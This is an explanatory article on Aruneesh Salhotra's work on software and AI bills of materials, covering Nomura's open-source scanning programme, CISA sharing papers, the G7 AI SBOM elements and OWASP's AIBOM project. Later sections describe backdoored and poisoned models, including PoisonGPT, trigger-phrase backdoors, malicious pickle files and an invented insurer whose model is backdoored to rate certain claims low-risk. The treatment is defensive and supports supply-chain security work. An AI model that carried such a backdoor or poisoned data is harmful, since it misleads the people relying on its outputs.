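# Aruneesh Salhotra on AI supply-chain transparency

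## Salhotra's background and his talks on open-source software

Aruneesh Salhotra is a security consultant in New York City who leads the AIBOM project at the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit whose volunteers write security guidance and tools. An AIBOM, or AI bill of materials, is a list of the models, datasets and software inside an AI system. SANS, a security training company, also describes him as co-lead of the OWASP AI Exchange, an open guide to AI security, and as principal of SNM Consulting. He works as a "fractional CISO", a part-time chief information security officer for companies that don't need a full-time one, and has taken part in work on software inventories at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). While consulting, he also worked at the investment bank Nomura, and the technology podcast The Tech Trek introduced him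 as Nomura's global head of application security. The dates of these jobs come only from Stackforce's *Aruneesh Salhotra*, an aggregator's copy of his CV. According to that copy, he worked at Nomura from July 2015 to November 2025, ran application security there from May 2021 to August 2024, and took over the AIBOM project in August 2025. An OWASP conference biography from September 2024 is consistent with the AIBOM date, since it lists the AI Exchange and a project on serverless computing but no AIBOM role.

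Salhotra has published little at length. Most of the public record consists of speaker biographies, talk summaries and podcast notes, which he or his hosts wrote to attract an audience. The biographies in Sessionize's *Aruneesh Salhotra*, on a site where speakers advertise their sessions, and SC Media's *Aruneesh Salhotra* share whole sentences, so they are effectively one source. AI Cloud Governance's *Aruneesh Salhotra* lists seven publications, including three interviews, a book and his own chapter in that book. That chapter, in Kaur and Wang's *97 Things Every Application Security Professional Should Know* (2024), and the transcript of a 2023 podcast interview are the best evidence of how he reasons. Groups he belonged to wrote many of the other documents that carry his name, so the wording is not necessarily his.

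### Bills of materials for software and for AI

Programmers assemble most applications from code that other people wrote. *Securing Open Source in Nomura's Software Supply Chain* (Wadge, 2018) was a talk at a London conference by Nick Wadge, Nomura's chief technology officer for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. He said that open-source code, which anyone may reuse, now often made up 90% of an application, a figure he took from Sonatype, a company that sells scanning tools. Wadge had become alarmed when he installed a programming framework on a hobby computer at home and one command pulled in hundreds, possibly thousands, of components, each of which depended on others. He could not tell whether they were genuine, so he switched the machine off.

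A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components and dependencies in a piece of software. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration called it "a nested inventory", and O'Reilly's *SBOM* quotes that definition alongside a comparison with the nutrition label on packaged food. The nesting matters because a flaw can be several layers below any component a developer chose. When researchers announce a flaw in a widely used library, every company that writes software has to find out whether it is affected. If a company has SBOMs on file for every application, one person can search them all for the library's name and the flawed versions. Otherwise, each team has to search its own code and may miss a copy that another library included. Many companies never check. According to Wadge, a year after the discovery of a flaw in the Java library Commons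 Collections, more than 18 million of 23.5 million downloads still contained it.

Most of these lists use one of two standard file formats, CycloneDX from OWASP or SPDX from the Linux Foundation. A shared format lets a buyer's tools read a supplier's list without anyone retyping it.

An ordinary SBOM leaves out much of what determines how an AI system behaves. Two systems can run on identical software libraries and still give different answers because their developers trained the models on different data. An AIBOM adds the models, the datasets and their provenance, meaning the record of where a component came from, who made it and how it has changed. Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024) summarises the Army's request to industry, which sought a list of everything needed "to build, train, validate, and configure AI models", along with the supply-chain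 relationships between those parts. If a public dataset turns out to contain poisoned or unlicensed material, a company needs to know which of its models were trained on it, including models it bought from someone else.

Governments have mostly treated this as an extension of the SBOM, calling it an "SBOM for AI". CISA reasoned in 2023 that AI is software, so models and the data they depend on belong in an SBOM too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) traces that position and the later support from the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, which issued a vision statement in 2025 and guidelines in 2026.

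### The scanning programme at Nomura

Salhotra's talks on open-source software come out of Nomura's attempt to find out what its own applications contained. Wadge says he began by having Sonatype analyse the bank's exposure. He kept the results private and won over his chief information officer with a one-page business case instead of the usual 35 pages. He then let developers try live scans of their own code at an internal fair, so that the rollout would not surprise them. Wadge does not mention Salhotra, who by Stackforce's dates was already a DevSecOps engineer at Nomura, building security checks into the bank's software delivery.

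The technique is software composition analysis (SCA). *Modern Approach to Software Composition Analysis*, Salhotra's chapter in the 2024 book, explains the traditional version. The tool reads the manifest, a file in which developers declare the packages their program needs, and identifies known vulnerabilities in those packages. It also helps a company comply with its software licences. Nomura used Sonatype's Nexus IQ, which checks each package against the bank's policies and raises an alert when a package breaks one. Wadge showed that a developer using a flawed version of Struts, a Java web framework, could see that moving up three versions would remove the problem.

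Four of the abstracts on Salhotra's Sessionize page share one outline, with small changes of title and order, so their agreement adds no evidence. A fifth, one sentence long, recommends running SCA during the build together with static analysis, which looks for flaws in the code a company's own developers wrote. Only *Implementing App Security Program with emphasis on SCA* names the bank. In it, Salhotra promises "Nomura's story" of handling an audit and an account of how the bank made scans mandatory. He opens with a disclaimer that the presentation reflects the "intended security posture" and that full compliance was still in progress, so the outline describes a plan partly carried out.

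The figures for the programme's results come from the vendor. Sonatype's *Nomura Transforms Software Supply Chain with 630% Scanning Increase* reports scanning coverage of 91% across 6,352 applications, which leaves roughly 570 uncovered. The 630% increase is between two six-month periods, and Sonatype does not give the starting number. High coverage also does not mean that the bank repaired the applications it scanned. Sonatype's account names other Nomura employees but not Salhotra. Sonatype (2025) announced that it had given the bank an award for its software supply chain that year. If the figures date from about then, they describe a period after he had stopped running application security. They support the view that a large bank can scan nearly everything it runs, but they are little evidence of how much he contributed.

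### What Salhotra recommends

Most of the advice in the shared outline concerns people. Salhotra wants legal, risk and control, IT security, IT management and training staff brought into the programme, and one heading covers how to "sell security to developers". One of his examples of supply-chain trouble, the Linksys case, shows why lawyers should be involved. It was a dispute over the GPL, a licence that obliges companies to publish source code when they distribute products containing GPL software. His examples also include security breaches at Equifax, the credit bureau, which lost personal data in 2017 after failing to patch an open-source component, and at SolarWinds, which shipped updates containing malicious code that attackers had inserted. An inventory would have helped directly with Equifax and Linksys, but much less with SolarWinds, because a list of legitimate components does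 not reveal that someone has tampered with the finished product.

In Nexus IQ, a company can set policy rules for the whole organisation (the "root"), a division or a single application. Salhotra calls writing the root rules "an art" and warns that no single set suits everybody. He wants several teams to review them and a controlled process for changing them. That caution makes sense, since one careless rule at the root could stop work across thousands of applications. As an example of what a licence rule can turn up, Wadge says the bank found components that purported to carry the permissive Apache 2 licence, then discovered that someone had changed them.

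Besides the audit, Salhotra's abstract describes linking scan results to the bank's configuration management database (CMDB), the register of a company's applications, machines and owners. In the Code to Cloud interview, *Views from a Fractional CISO delivering complete security*, he says that companies constantly add and retire applications, and that an incomplete register undermines everything that relies on it, including most of their automation. For each application he wants to know the business owner, the technical owner, the support owner and the person to call when things go wrong. Asked which tool he could not live without, he named the CMDB. "You can only protect what you know about," he said of assets that companies expose without realising it. An SBOM can show that application X contains a flawed library, but the bank needs the register to know whether X is still running and who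 is responsible for fixing it.

In the short version of *Implementing App Security Program with emphasis on SCA*, Salhotra says that more than 80% of applications use open source and contain at least one vulnerability "waiting to be exploited". He cites no source, but a simple calculation suggests the figure is plausible. Wadge reported that in 2017 one in eight downloads from Maven Central, the main public store of Java components, contained a known vulnerability. If each component in an application independently carried that risk, an application with twelve components would have about an 80% chance (1 − (7/8)¹²) of containing at least one vulnerable component.

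In his own interview, however, Salhotra contradicts the phrase "waiting to be exploited" by criticising scanners that condemn a whole library when "I'm not even calling this particular method". A library may hold hundreds of functions, and the flaw may be in only one. If the application never calls that function, an attacker usually cannot exploit the flaw through that application. Future of Application Security's *Aruneesh Salhotra on Why Security is Everyone’s Job* (2024) lists the two techniques he favours for checking this: a call graph, which maps which functions call which, and runtime SCA, which monitors the code a running program uses. A call graph can miss calls that a program chooses only while running, and a week of runtime monitoring can miss a function that runs once a year.

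This is what he means by prioritisation, and it requires more than an SBOM. The SBOM shows that a company has the library, but whether the company is affected also depends on how the application uses it. In Code to Cloud, he advises a company with 10,000 open issues to weigh them by business context and by evidence of real attacks, including EPSS, a public score of how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. According to Sonatype, Nomura later took a similar approach. Its pre-release checks combine scan results into a risk score and use CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have already exploited.

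Salhotra advises against a "big bang" rollout, which imposes every rule on every team at once, and prefers "baby steps". He doesn't explain why in the outline, but old applications carry years of accumulated flaws, and a bank that blocked them all at once would have trouble releasing anything, including urgent repairs. He suggests that the company "grandfather" existing vulnerabilities, tolerating them for now and recording them as technical debt, meaning work it has postponed but still needs to do. He lists pros and cons of this approach. The obvious danger is that the recorded flaws will be forgotten. For legacy systems that nobody can repair, he suggests in the interview limiting the damage, for example by dividing the network so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest.

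Waivers raise the same difficulty. A waiver lets a team keep using a component that breaks policy, and in Salhotra's scheme a team may need one either to release a component from quarantine or to exempt an application. Nomura built a light process for granting waivers, and Salhotra reports that developers were happy with it. He then asks "But what next" when the waivers are about to expire and the risk remains. An expiry date is useful because it forces someone to look at the risk again, but if the team has done no repair work by then, the company must either renew the waiver or block software it depends on. The abstract lists remediation as a topic for the talk but gives no solution.

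### CycloneDX and the abstracts on AI

One of Salhotra's sessions, *CycloneDX*, is explicitly about bills of materials. In it he tells developers to generate an SBOM for their application to manage their risk, but the abstract is a single sentence defining the format. The topic is closely related to his scanning work. An SCA scan reports the vulnerabilities known that day, whereas a company can keep an SBOM, check it again when researchers announce a new flaw, or give it to a customer. He makes none of these points in the abstract, which establishes little more than his interest in SBOMs.

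His two Sessionize abstracts on AI are undated. "Practical Step-by-step Guide for Organizations to embrace AI Safely and Securely" is for companies deciding where to use AI. He says a company should look past the hype for problems that AI can solve, and set up a steering committee of leaders from different parts of the business to keep projects in line with its aims and ethical standards. He also wants legal compliance built into each project and continued monitoring after launch, with recalibration when a system drifts from what the company expected. "Code Generation - Advantages, Risks and Mitigation Controls" is about developers who let AI write code. He recommends choosing suitable projects, considering licensing, and checking that every piece of generated code respects privacy, security and legal limits. He is much warmer about the technology than one might expect from a security officer,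 and praises it for letting people try ideas that were too slow or complex to code by hand.

Across the two abstracts, Salhotra repeats the Nomura talks' recommendations for cross-departmental committees, licence checks and gradual adoption, but leaves out the inventory. He does not mention an AIBOM or ask the company to list its models or the data behind them in either abstract. The omission is odd, especially in the first, because a steering committee cannot monitor AI systems that it does not know the company has, and he had already made the same argument about cloud services.

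A fuller version of the code talk, scheduled for an OWASP conference in San Francisco on 26 September 2024, does not mention AIBOMs either, but it comes closer to the problem. In *AI Code Generation*, Salhotra (2024) lists copyright infringement, poisoning attacks and "hallucinated dependencies" among the risks, and recommends code review, testing and controlled rollouts. A hallucinated dependency is a nonexistent package that an AI model recommends. An attacker who notices the invented name can publish a malicious package under it and wait for developers to install it. An ordinary SBOM would list that package once a developer added it, but would not record which model had suggested it.

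## The CISA working group on sharing software inventories

Salhotra's advice on scanning applies to code that a company can inspect itself. For software it buys, a company usually has to get the list of components (the SBOM) from the supplier, who may refuse. Josh Bressers, a podcast host whose employer sells SBOM software, recalls meeting someone from an aircraft manufacturer whose suppliers were "just saying no". Bressers attributed the refusals to contracts that did not mention SBOMs. By early 2024 Salhotra belonged to a CISA working group that studied how companies share SBOMs, which is his clearest connection to US government work on them.

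### Salhotra's part in the group

CISA (2024) scheduled Salhotra, Chris Blask and Ian Dunbar-Hall to give a 15-minute report on the Sharing and Exchanging working group at SBOM-a-Rama, a four-hour meeting about SBOMs on 29 February 2024. The slides that CISA (2024) posted don't name any speakers, so the record shows only that he was due to present.

He is also one of 20 contributors to CISA's *SBOM Sharing Primer*, where he is listed under his company, SNM Consulting. Livesay (2024) reports in *CISA-facilitated community group offers guidance on SBOM sharing use cases* that the Primer came out on 3 May 2024. The other contributors include Blask, Dunbar-Hall and people from Google, Red Hat, Honeywell and CISA. The list is alphabetical by first name and doesn't show who wrote what. No contributor is listed under a bank and none of the examples comes from banking, so the Primer shows no sign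 that Salhotra drew on his years at Nomura. He may also have worked on a companion paper, CISA's *SBOM Sharing Roles and Considerations*, but the agency's summary of it lists no contributors.

CISA published these papers on its website, but they are not government policy. The SBOM Community says in a standard notice that CISA "did not draft and is not the author" of the work and does not endorse the views in it. The agency supplied a venue and logistics, let anyone join, and did not ask the participants for a collective opinion. Salhotra helped this group of practitioners describe what companies were already doing.

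### Three roles and three phases

In CISA's *Public Listening Sessions on Advancing SBOM Technology, Processes, and Practices* (2024), participants raised problems such as sharing several SBOMs together and checking that a list is genuine. The working group mainly contributed a vocabulary for such problems. An SBOM "author" creates the list and a "consumer" receives it. The group added a "distributor", who receives SBOMs to pass them on, because some organisations, such as the operator of a public software registry, neither produce the lists nor use the data. A company can hold more than one role.

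The group divided sharing into three phases taken from a 2023 report by CISA and the US Department of Energy. Discovery is how the consumer learns that an SBOM exists and how to get it. Access covers the controls on who may see it, and transport is the transfer itself. The group rated each phase as low, medium or high "sophistication", meaning the time, money, expertise, effort and tooling the method takes. Discovery rates low if the consumer has to ask for the SBOM, medium if there is a known website for finding it, and high if the consumer is automatically notified of new SBOMs.

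The simplest of the six examples in the Primer is an SBOM sent by email. A customer writes to the vendor of a program it already runs. The vendor's legal and production teams check that the customer is genuine and that export controls or sanctions do not forbid the transfer. The vendor then sends a non-disclosure agreement by encrypted email and replies with the SBOM once the customer has signed. Discovery is low because the customer had to ask, and transport is low because the SBOM is sent as an attachment. Access is medium because the vendor vets each request and the encrypted email requires proof of identity. The vendor keeps close control, but a company that uses 300 products, each updated four times a year, would need 1,200 such exchanges annually to keep its SBOMs current.

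Open-source projects can avoid nearly all of that work. In another example, a project's maintainers automatically generate an SBOM with each release and publish it beside the code, under a file name that follows a shared convention. Anyone can download it anonymously, and a customer's update tools can detect a new release and fetch the matching list. Discovery is medium rather than high because only some packages have a reliable link back to the project that made them. Transport is medium because the customer has to keep checking for new lists instead of receiving them. Access is low because there are no controls, which suits a project whose code is public.

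| Example | Discovery | Access | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial software, by email | Low | Medium | Low |
| Commercial software, through a vendor's portal | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Commercial software, through a portal with customers vetted in advance | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Open-source software, published with the code | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Open-source software, through a searchable registry | High | Medium | High |
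| Commercial software, along a car industry supply chain | Medium | High | Medium |

The group warns that a more sophisticated way of sharing is not necessarily mature or preferred. The registry gets the highest ratings in the table, yet the group calls such registries immature and says few organisations use them. The ratings are also rough. The group says it ordered the examples from least to most sophisticated, but by its own scores the open-source project should come before the vetted portal, and the car industry before the registry.

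The ratings do not measure whether an SBOM is correct. The group assumed that a list already existed and did not cover its accuracy, creation or later use. In the car industry example, a company that makes navigation software gives its SBOM to the maker of a dashboard system, who bundles it with its own and passes both to the carmaker. If the navigation company left a library out of its SBOM, the carmaker receives an incomplete list however well the transfer works. The group acknowledges in a footnote that combining lists raises this question but does not address it.

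### From software to AI models

The Institute for Security and Technology traces CISA's view that models belong in SBOMs to an August 2023 article by Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring. In June 2024 another community group, the SBOM for AI Tiger Team, began working out what that would involve. Helen Oakley of the software company SAP led it with Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest and Dmitry Raidman of Cybeats, two companies in the SBOM business. Its minutes, *SBOM for AI (AIBOM) Tiger Team working group*, run to September 2025.

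The team decided to settle how people would use such a list before choosing what to put in it. One proposed use was inventory, so that a company could find every copy of a particular version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, or every model trained on LAION-5B, a public collection of images. Members disagreed about traits that are neither bugs nor security flaws, such as a model's tendency to classify colours differently. They also worried about models that keep changing, since a bill of materials describes only one version. In August 2024 they agreed to start with "shippable models" and postpone the harder case of models that keep changing.

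Salhotra's name does not appear in the minutes. Some attendance lists are incomplete, so he may have joined a call, but nothing in the minutes supports crediting him with the AI work. The links to his own group are slight. Dunbar-Hall attended one meeting in February 2025, and a participant suggested the Sharing Primer as one of three possible models for the layout of the team's paper.

In June 2025 Bardenstein said the paper, which covers six main uses, was "weeks away from completion" and that CISA would publish it after a review (Livesay, 2025, *Community-led SBOM project identifying AI use cases enters final stages at CISA*). The SPDX AI Working Group dates the latest draft to 23 June. By 18 August the team's notes listed CISA's publication as having an "undefined timeline", pending new leadership. Members broadly accepted a proposal to continue choosing data fields at OWASP's GenAI Security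 Project. OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) connects the team's paper with the AIBOM Generator, a tool that is now part of the GenAI Security Project. Salhotra leads a different OWASP project.

Other SBOM work was also leaving CISA. Allan Friedman, who had built up the government's SBOM programme and contributed to the Sharing Primer, has since left the agency. He told Bressers that the agency's mission had become "a little more narrow". The SBOM Operations Working Group's *Improving Risk Management Decisions with SBOM Data* (2025) began as a community draft at CISA in April 2025. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, published a paper of that title in September.

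CISA continued to write its own guidance with other governments, including *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which it produced with 17 partner agencies. Unlike the Primer, that document is an official publication. Pressure on suppliers to the US government eased in January 2026, when the White House budget office withdrew its rule that suppliers must attest to their security practices and left each agency to judge the risk, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

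### The G7 minimum elements for AI

On 12 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance on what an SBOM for AI should contain, issued jointly with the other G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies and the European Union. According to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), Italy's ACN and Germany's BSI led the work. French agency ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) also credits them with negotiating the text. The guidance names no individuals, so it offers no evidence that Salhotra took part.

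It sets out 50 elements in seven clusters, to be used on top of an ordinary SBOM.

| Cluster | Elements | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when, and with which tool |
| System-level properties | 9 | The parts of the whole system and how data moves between them |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, maker, training methods and licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Where the data came from, what it contains and how sensitive it is |
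| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, and a link to a list of the hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and measures such as uptime |

If someone poisons a public dataset, a company can use the dataset's identifier to find which of its models used it, and the hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, to check whether they used the poisoned copy. The model description should also cover lineage, meaning the earlier models this one was built from. The company can then find a model whose own training data was clean but whose parent model was trained on the poisoned dataset.

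The minimum elements are voluntary. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says they create no requirements or standards, do not cover everything, and will need revision as the technology develops. The group considered including how much an AI system decides on its own, which would help in judging the damage a compromised system could do, but left this out because countries may handle it differently. It also says that an SBOM for AI is not enough by itself and that companies need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. Although the elements are voluntary, Morgan Lewis expects customers to start asking for these lists in contracts and security questionnaires.

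In their memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Nick Leiserson object that a voluntary list can't serve as a baseline. They also find some elements too open-ended and criticise the G7 for drafting the guidance without broad community input. Friedman has a stake in that last complaint because he built the community process he finds missing. The vagueness is easy to confirm. Under "security controls", the guidance gives encryption and access controls as examples, but also "physical controls" and "technical controls". Two suppliers with identical protections could fill in that field differently, and software could not compare their answers.

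### When the supplier keeps its model closed

The sharing group's problems become harder when a company such as a bank buys a customer-service assistant that runs on a closed model, which stays on its maker's servers and is available to customers over the internet. The bank asks the assistant's vendor for a list, and the vendor has to ask the model's maker, so the chain has one more company than in the email example. Like the maker of the dashboard system, the vendor is the author of the SBOM for its own code and the distributor of whatever the model's maker provides.

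The vendor can fill in the model's name and usually its version. It can't calculate a hash because it never receives the model file, and under the G7 guidance it should mark that value as unknown. A non-disclosure agreement may not help with the training data. Such an agreement works when a supplier is willing to tell customers what it hides from competitors, but according to the Institute for Security and Technology, many of the largest model makers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. The training data and lineage fields will often be empty for the models that most people use.

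Keeping the list current is also difficult. CISA warns that online software changes so often that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both supplier and customer, and suggests that an automated connection could supply snapshots instead. A closed model can also change on its maker's servers without the bank installing anything. The bank also cannot easily check the list it receives. Customers of ordinary software can run analysis tools on the finished program to look for unlisted components, but the bank has no model file to analyse.

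Under CISA's July 2026 guidance, an SBOM's author should state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld, and customers may treat the SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential data. This improves on a blank field because the bank could tell whether a vendor doesn't know the information or won't share it. But the rule applies to that document's 17 data fields, which describe software in general and include nothing about training data. CISA chose not to add fields for AI and referred readers to the G7 list instead.

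Friedman and Leiserson propose recording such gaps in AI systems as "known unknowns". They also suggest that governments and customers could begin by requiring suppliers to track their components and answer questions about them, without handing over the whole list. For example, a European company could ask for an assurance that a model's training data met privacy law. The US Commerce Department made a similar compromise in its rule on Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. Morgan Lewis says the department dropped a plan to make companies file SBOMs after companies objected that the information was sensitive. Companies must instead certify that they have checked their supply chains, and show their records on request. A model maker could accept such terms without revealing its datasets to every customer, but customers would have to rely on its word, backed by contract law and perhaps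 an outside certifier.

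## The OWASP AIBOM project and the case for listing models and datasets

OWASP launched its AIBOM project in 2025, when the G7 had published only a vision statement on the subject. Salhotra leads the project and is its contact for sponsors. The Sessionize page *Yuvaraj Govindarajulu* lists Govindarajulu, who researches attacks against AI systems, as co-lead. The launch announcement is unsigned, so its argument can be attributed only to the project, though Salhotra may have written it.

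### The project's argument

In that announcement, OWASP argues that because companies increasingly rely on AI for important decisions, they need to know how their models were built, where the data came from and what could go wrong. They often don't know, because other people made most of the parts. SC Media's *OWASP’s cure for a sick AI supply chain* describes developers combining models, plug-ins, training data and adapters from all over the internet, sometimes without asking where they came from. An adapter is a small file that customises a large general-purpose model for one task, such as summarising legal documents.

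Users also cannot learn these things by inspecting the finished system. A reviewer can read ordinary code and follow its logic, but a model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and reading them does not reveal which data produced them. Nousheen Begum, a compliance officer at a healthcare software company, says in RSAC's *AIBOM in Action* that a code review would never catch an attacker who had poisoned the training data.

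The project's answer is a list. It wants companies to record four kinds of information:

- the model's lineage and provenance
- its training datasets and their sources
- its known risks and vulnerabilities
- its dependencies and other third-party components

Users can search the lineage and dependencies as they would an SBOM. Auditors can check the dataset records against privacy and licensing rules. Buyers can use the risk entries to compare models, but these entries need more upkeep than the rest because researchers may find new flaws in a model for years after its release, while its lineage does not change.

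OWASP goes too far when it says AIBOMs ensure that AI systems are "auditable, traceable, and trustworthy". A good list makes a system easier to audit and trace, but it may also show that the system is untrustworthy.

### The roadmap and its results

The project published a roadmap with five phases. The project's main planned product was a guide to putting AIBOMs into practice, for readers ranging from regulators to developers. In August 2025, Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Greater AI Supply Chain Transparency as GenAI Adoption Surges* reported that OWASP was aiming to release the guide that October. The roadmap later gave the release date as February 2026.

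| Phase | Planned date | Public result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guide | February 2026 | No sign of a finished guide |
| Format review and standardisation | February 2026 | A format guide from another OWASP group |
| Open-source tools | March 2026 | A generator, but in another OWASP project |
| Funding | Fundraising from December 2025 | At least one corporate sponsor |
| Promotion | Conference applications in January 2026 | An AIBOM session at an OWASP conference, with no stated link to the project |

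The guide may exist somewhere obscure, so failing to find it is weak evidence that the project didn't finish it. A guide to the format does exist, but OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML BOM* (2026) credits the CycloneDX AI/ML Working Group. That fits the project's plan to let CycloneDX define the format, though it is little evidence of what Salhotra's team contributed. The project's sponsor is Prediction Guard, an AI company whose head of sales strategy announced the deal (Bowen, in *Why Prediction Guard is Sponsoring the OWASP AIBOM Project*). On this evidence, the project has attracted support, but its own guidance and tools are hard to identify.

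### Salhotra's own statements

Salhotra does not appear to have published a talk, article or podcast on AIBOMs. His biography on the SANS course page for *Applied Data Science and AI/Machine Learning for Cybersecurity Professionals* describes him as a member of the Forbes Technology Council and a frequent speaker at conferences such as RSA and Black Hat, but lists no talk titles. His chapter in the O'Reilly book is about scanning open-source code.

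Two conference sessions on AIBOMs could easily be mistaken for Salhotra's. SoCal Linux Expo's *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2025) names no speaker. OWASP (2026) lists only Anitha Dakamarri, a security engineer at DFIN, for a session on SBOMs and AIBOMs at its anniversary conference in September 2026. Salhotra is on the programme of OWASP's June 2026 conference in Vienna, alongside Rob van der Veer, but OWASP describes that session as a showcase for the AI Exchange.

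Salhotra's closest known talk is the one on CycloneDX, whose abstract covers only software. The AIBOM project's case for listing models and datasets follows naturally from his advice, at Nomura and in interviews, that companies must know what they run before they can protect it. But there is no known quote of him making that case.

### What can go wrong with other people's models and data

Some model files can run malicious code on the computer that opens them. Developers often save models with pickle, a Python format that can contain commands as well as data, and the commands run when a program loads the file. An attacker could use them to steal passwords before anyone uses the model. A newer format, safetensors, avoids this by storing the weights without executable code.

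Even a file that is safe to open can contain a model that someone has tampered with. SC Media cites PoisonGPT, a demonstration that a manipulated model could pass tests and still give false information. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as an unusual phrase. An attacker can sometimes create a backdoor without access to the model by planting examples in a public dataset that a developer later uses for training.

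Other problems can start without an attacker. The developer of a free adapter may delete it, which can break the products that download it, or change its licence, which can make those products unlawful to sell. After a deletion, a stranger may take over the abandoned page and upload a malicious file under the old name.

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) measured how far suspect models had spread. They began with 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in its database by January 2026. All were on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The flags cover backdoors, files that can run code when loaded, and unsafe operations that run while the model is in use. They searched GitHub, a public host for source code, for each model's exact name, and used Hugging Face's records to find models built from the flagged ones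 and public applications that referred to them.

They found 3,757 of the flagged models (22.1%) in at least one software project. The models' names appeared in more than 21,000 places across more than 5,000 projects. The names also appeared in 185 software packages and over 1,200 applications. Developers had made 419 other models from the flagged ones. One model, which classifies the sentiment of a text, had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects.

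These figures measure exposure, not attacks. A file can be flagged because it is capable of running code, without proof that anyone hid malicious code in it, and a project may name a model that it never loads. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used the models. None of the patterns included a check on where the model came from, so such checks are evidently not routine. The method picks out common patterns, so it could miss precautions that only a few developers take, and it cannot detect checks that a company makes outside its code.

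The researchers could find affected projects because the code was public and searchable by model name. A company's own products are usually private, but an AIBOM would let the company search them the same way.

### An illustration: one adapter in three products

In this invented example, an insurer downloads a general model, A, from a public site. It adds B, an independent developer's adapter that improves how the model handles legal language, and trains the model further on C, a public dataset of accident reports. Over two years, its teams reuse these parts in four products.

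| Product | What its AIBOM lists |
|---|---|
| Claims summariser | Model A with extra training on dataset C, and adapter B |
| Contract search | Model A and adapter B |
| Fraud checker | Model D, which the insurer made by merging A and B |
| Customer chatbot | Model A with extra training on dataset C |

B's developer withdraws the adapter. The insurer searches its AIBOMs for B and finds the claims summariser and contract search. It also finds the fraud checker, because D's entry lists B in its lineage. A search of the fraud checker's files would not have found the adapter, because B's weights had been merged into D's. The chatbot is unaffected, so its team can keep working.

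The insurer can then look up the owner of each affected product in its register of applications, which Salhotra wants companies to keep complete. The owners check whether the licence lets them keep using their stored copies and, if not, look for a replacement. If a stranger then takes over B's old page and uploads a malicious file, its hash will differ from the one in the AIBOMs, so a deployment tool that compares the two can reject it. The insurer needs that tool as well as the AIBOMs, because an AIBOM can't block a file by itself.

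Suppose that A has contained a backdoor from the start. Its maker, or an employee acting alone, trained it to describe any claim containing a certain phrase as low-risk. Every entry for A in the four AIBOMs is correct, including the name, version, licence and maker. The hash matches too, because the backdoor was already in the file the maker published. Nothing in the AIBOMs would lead the insurer to suspect A. But once somebody else discovers the backdoor, the insurer can use the AIBOMs to find within minutes that all four products depend on A.

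### Incomplete lists

The insurer's search works only if the lists are complete, and the public information about most models is patchy. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected records of 2,942,466 models, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran OWASP's AIBOM Generator on each. The tool gathers what it can from a model's public page and files and writes a list in the CycloneDX format. It scores the list out of 100 by how many of the expected fields are filled, deducting points when too many important ones are missing. The average score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7.

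| Information | Share of AIBOMs that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 0.22% |

If someone poisoned a public dataset, a company could not learn from about three in five of these AIBOMs whether the model had used it. The low scores are partly the publishers' fault. Technical limitations appeared in only 7.16% of AIBOMs for models with neither a linked paper nor a named dataset, compared with 49.04% for models with both.

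The tool is probably partly to blame too. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although model pages often have a section for it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear. The scoring also errs in the opposite direction by giving credit for fields with nothing useful in them. Nearly every AIBOM had a description, but only 211 of those descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

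Better tools can recover only what a publisher has recorded somewhere. According to Red Hat Research's *AI BOM for Compliance and Security*, a model's lineage and the characteristics of its training data may be impossible to capture reliably after training. The obvious remedy is to have the training software write the list as it runs, although this would not help with the millions of models already in circulation. Erfan and colleagues describe a tool that does this, AIBoMGen, which records the datasets, the model and the computing environment during training and signs the result.

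Buyers' own records of the AI they use can also be incomplete. Begum says companies would tell her they had approved two or three AI tools, and a proper inventory would then show dozens, including browser plug-ins and AI features inside software they already paid for. She doesn't say how many companies she looked at. She recommends first surveying employees about what they use, which costs little and needs no agreed format.

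Friedman, the former CISA official, worried in 2025 that companies would adopt AIBOMs too early. "We're going to implement it before we know what it is," he told an audience in Las Vegas, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The G7's list of minimum elements has since addressed part of that concern. The magazine also quotes Sajeeb Lohani of the security company Bugcrowd, who would put AI components in the ordinary SBOM instead of a separate document. He has a point, since two lists for one product can become inconsistent. But the two options differ less than they seem to, because CycloneDX can describe models in the same format as software, and Rajbahadur et al. (2025) added 36 fields to SPDX so that it can too.

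### False lists

A supplier might also fill in every field and lie. The most common technical response is signing, which OWASP recommends for AIBOMs in its top ten risks for language-model applications. The supplier uses a secret key to produce a signature for the AIBOM, and customers check it with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the AIBOM since it was signed. But a signature proves only who issued the AIBOM and that nobody has changed it, so a supplier can still sign one that contains false information.

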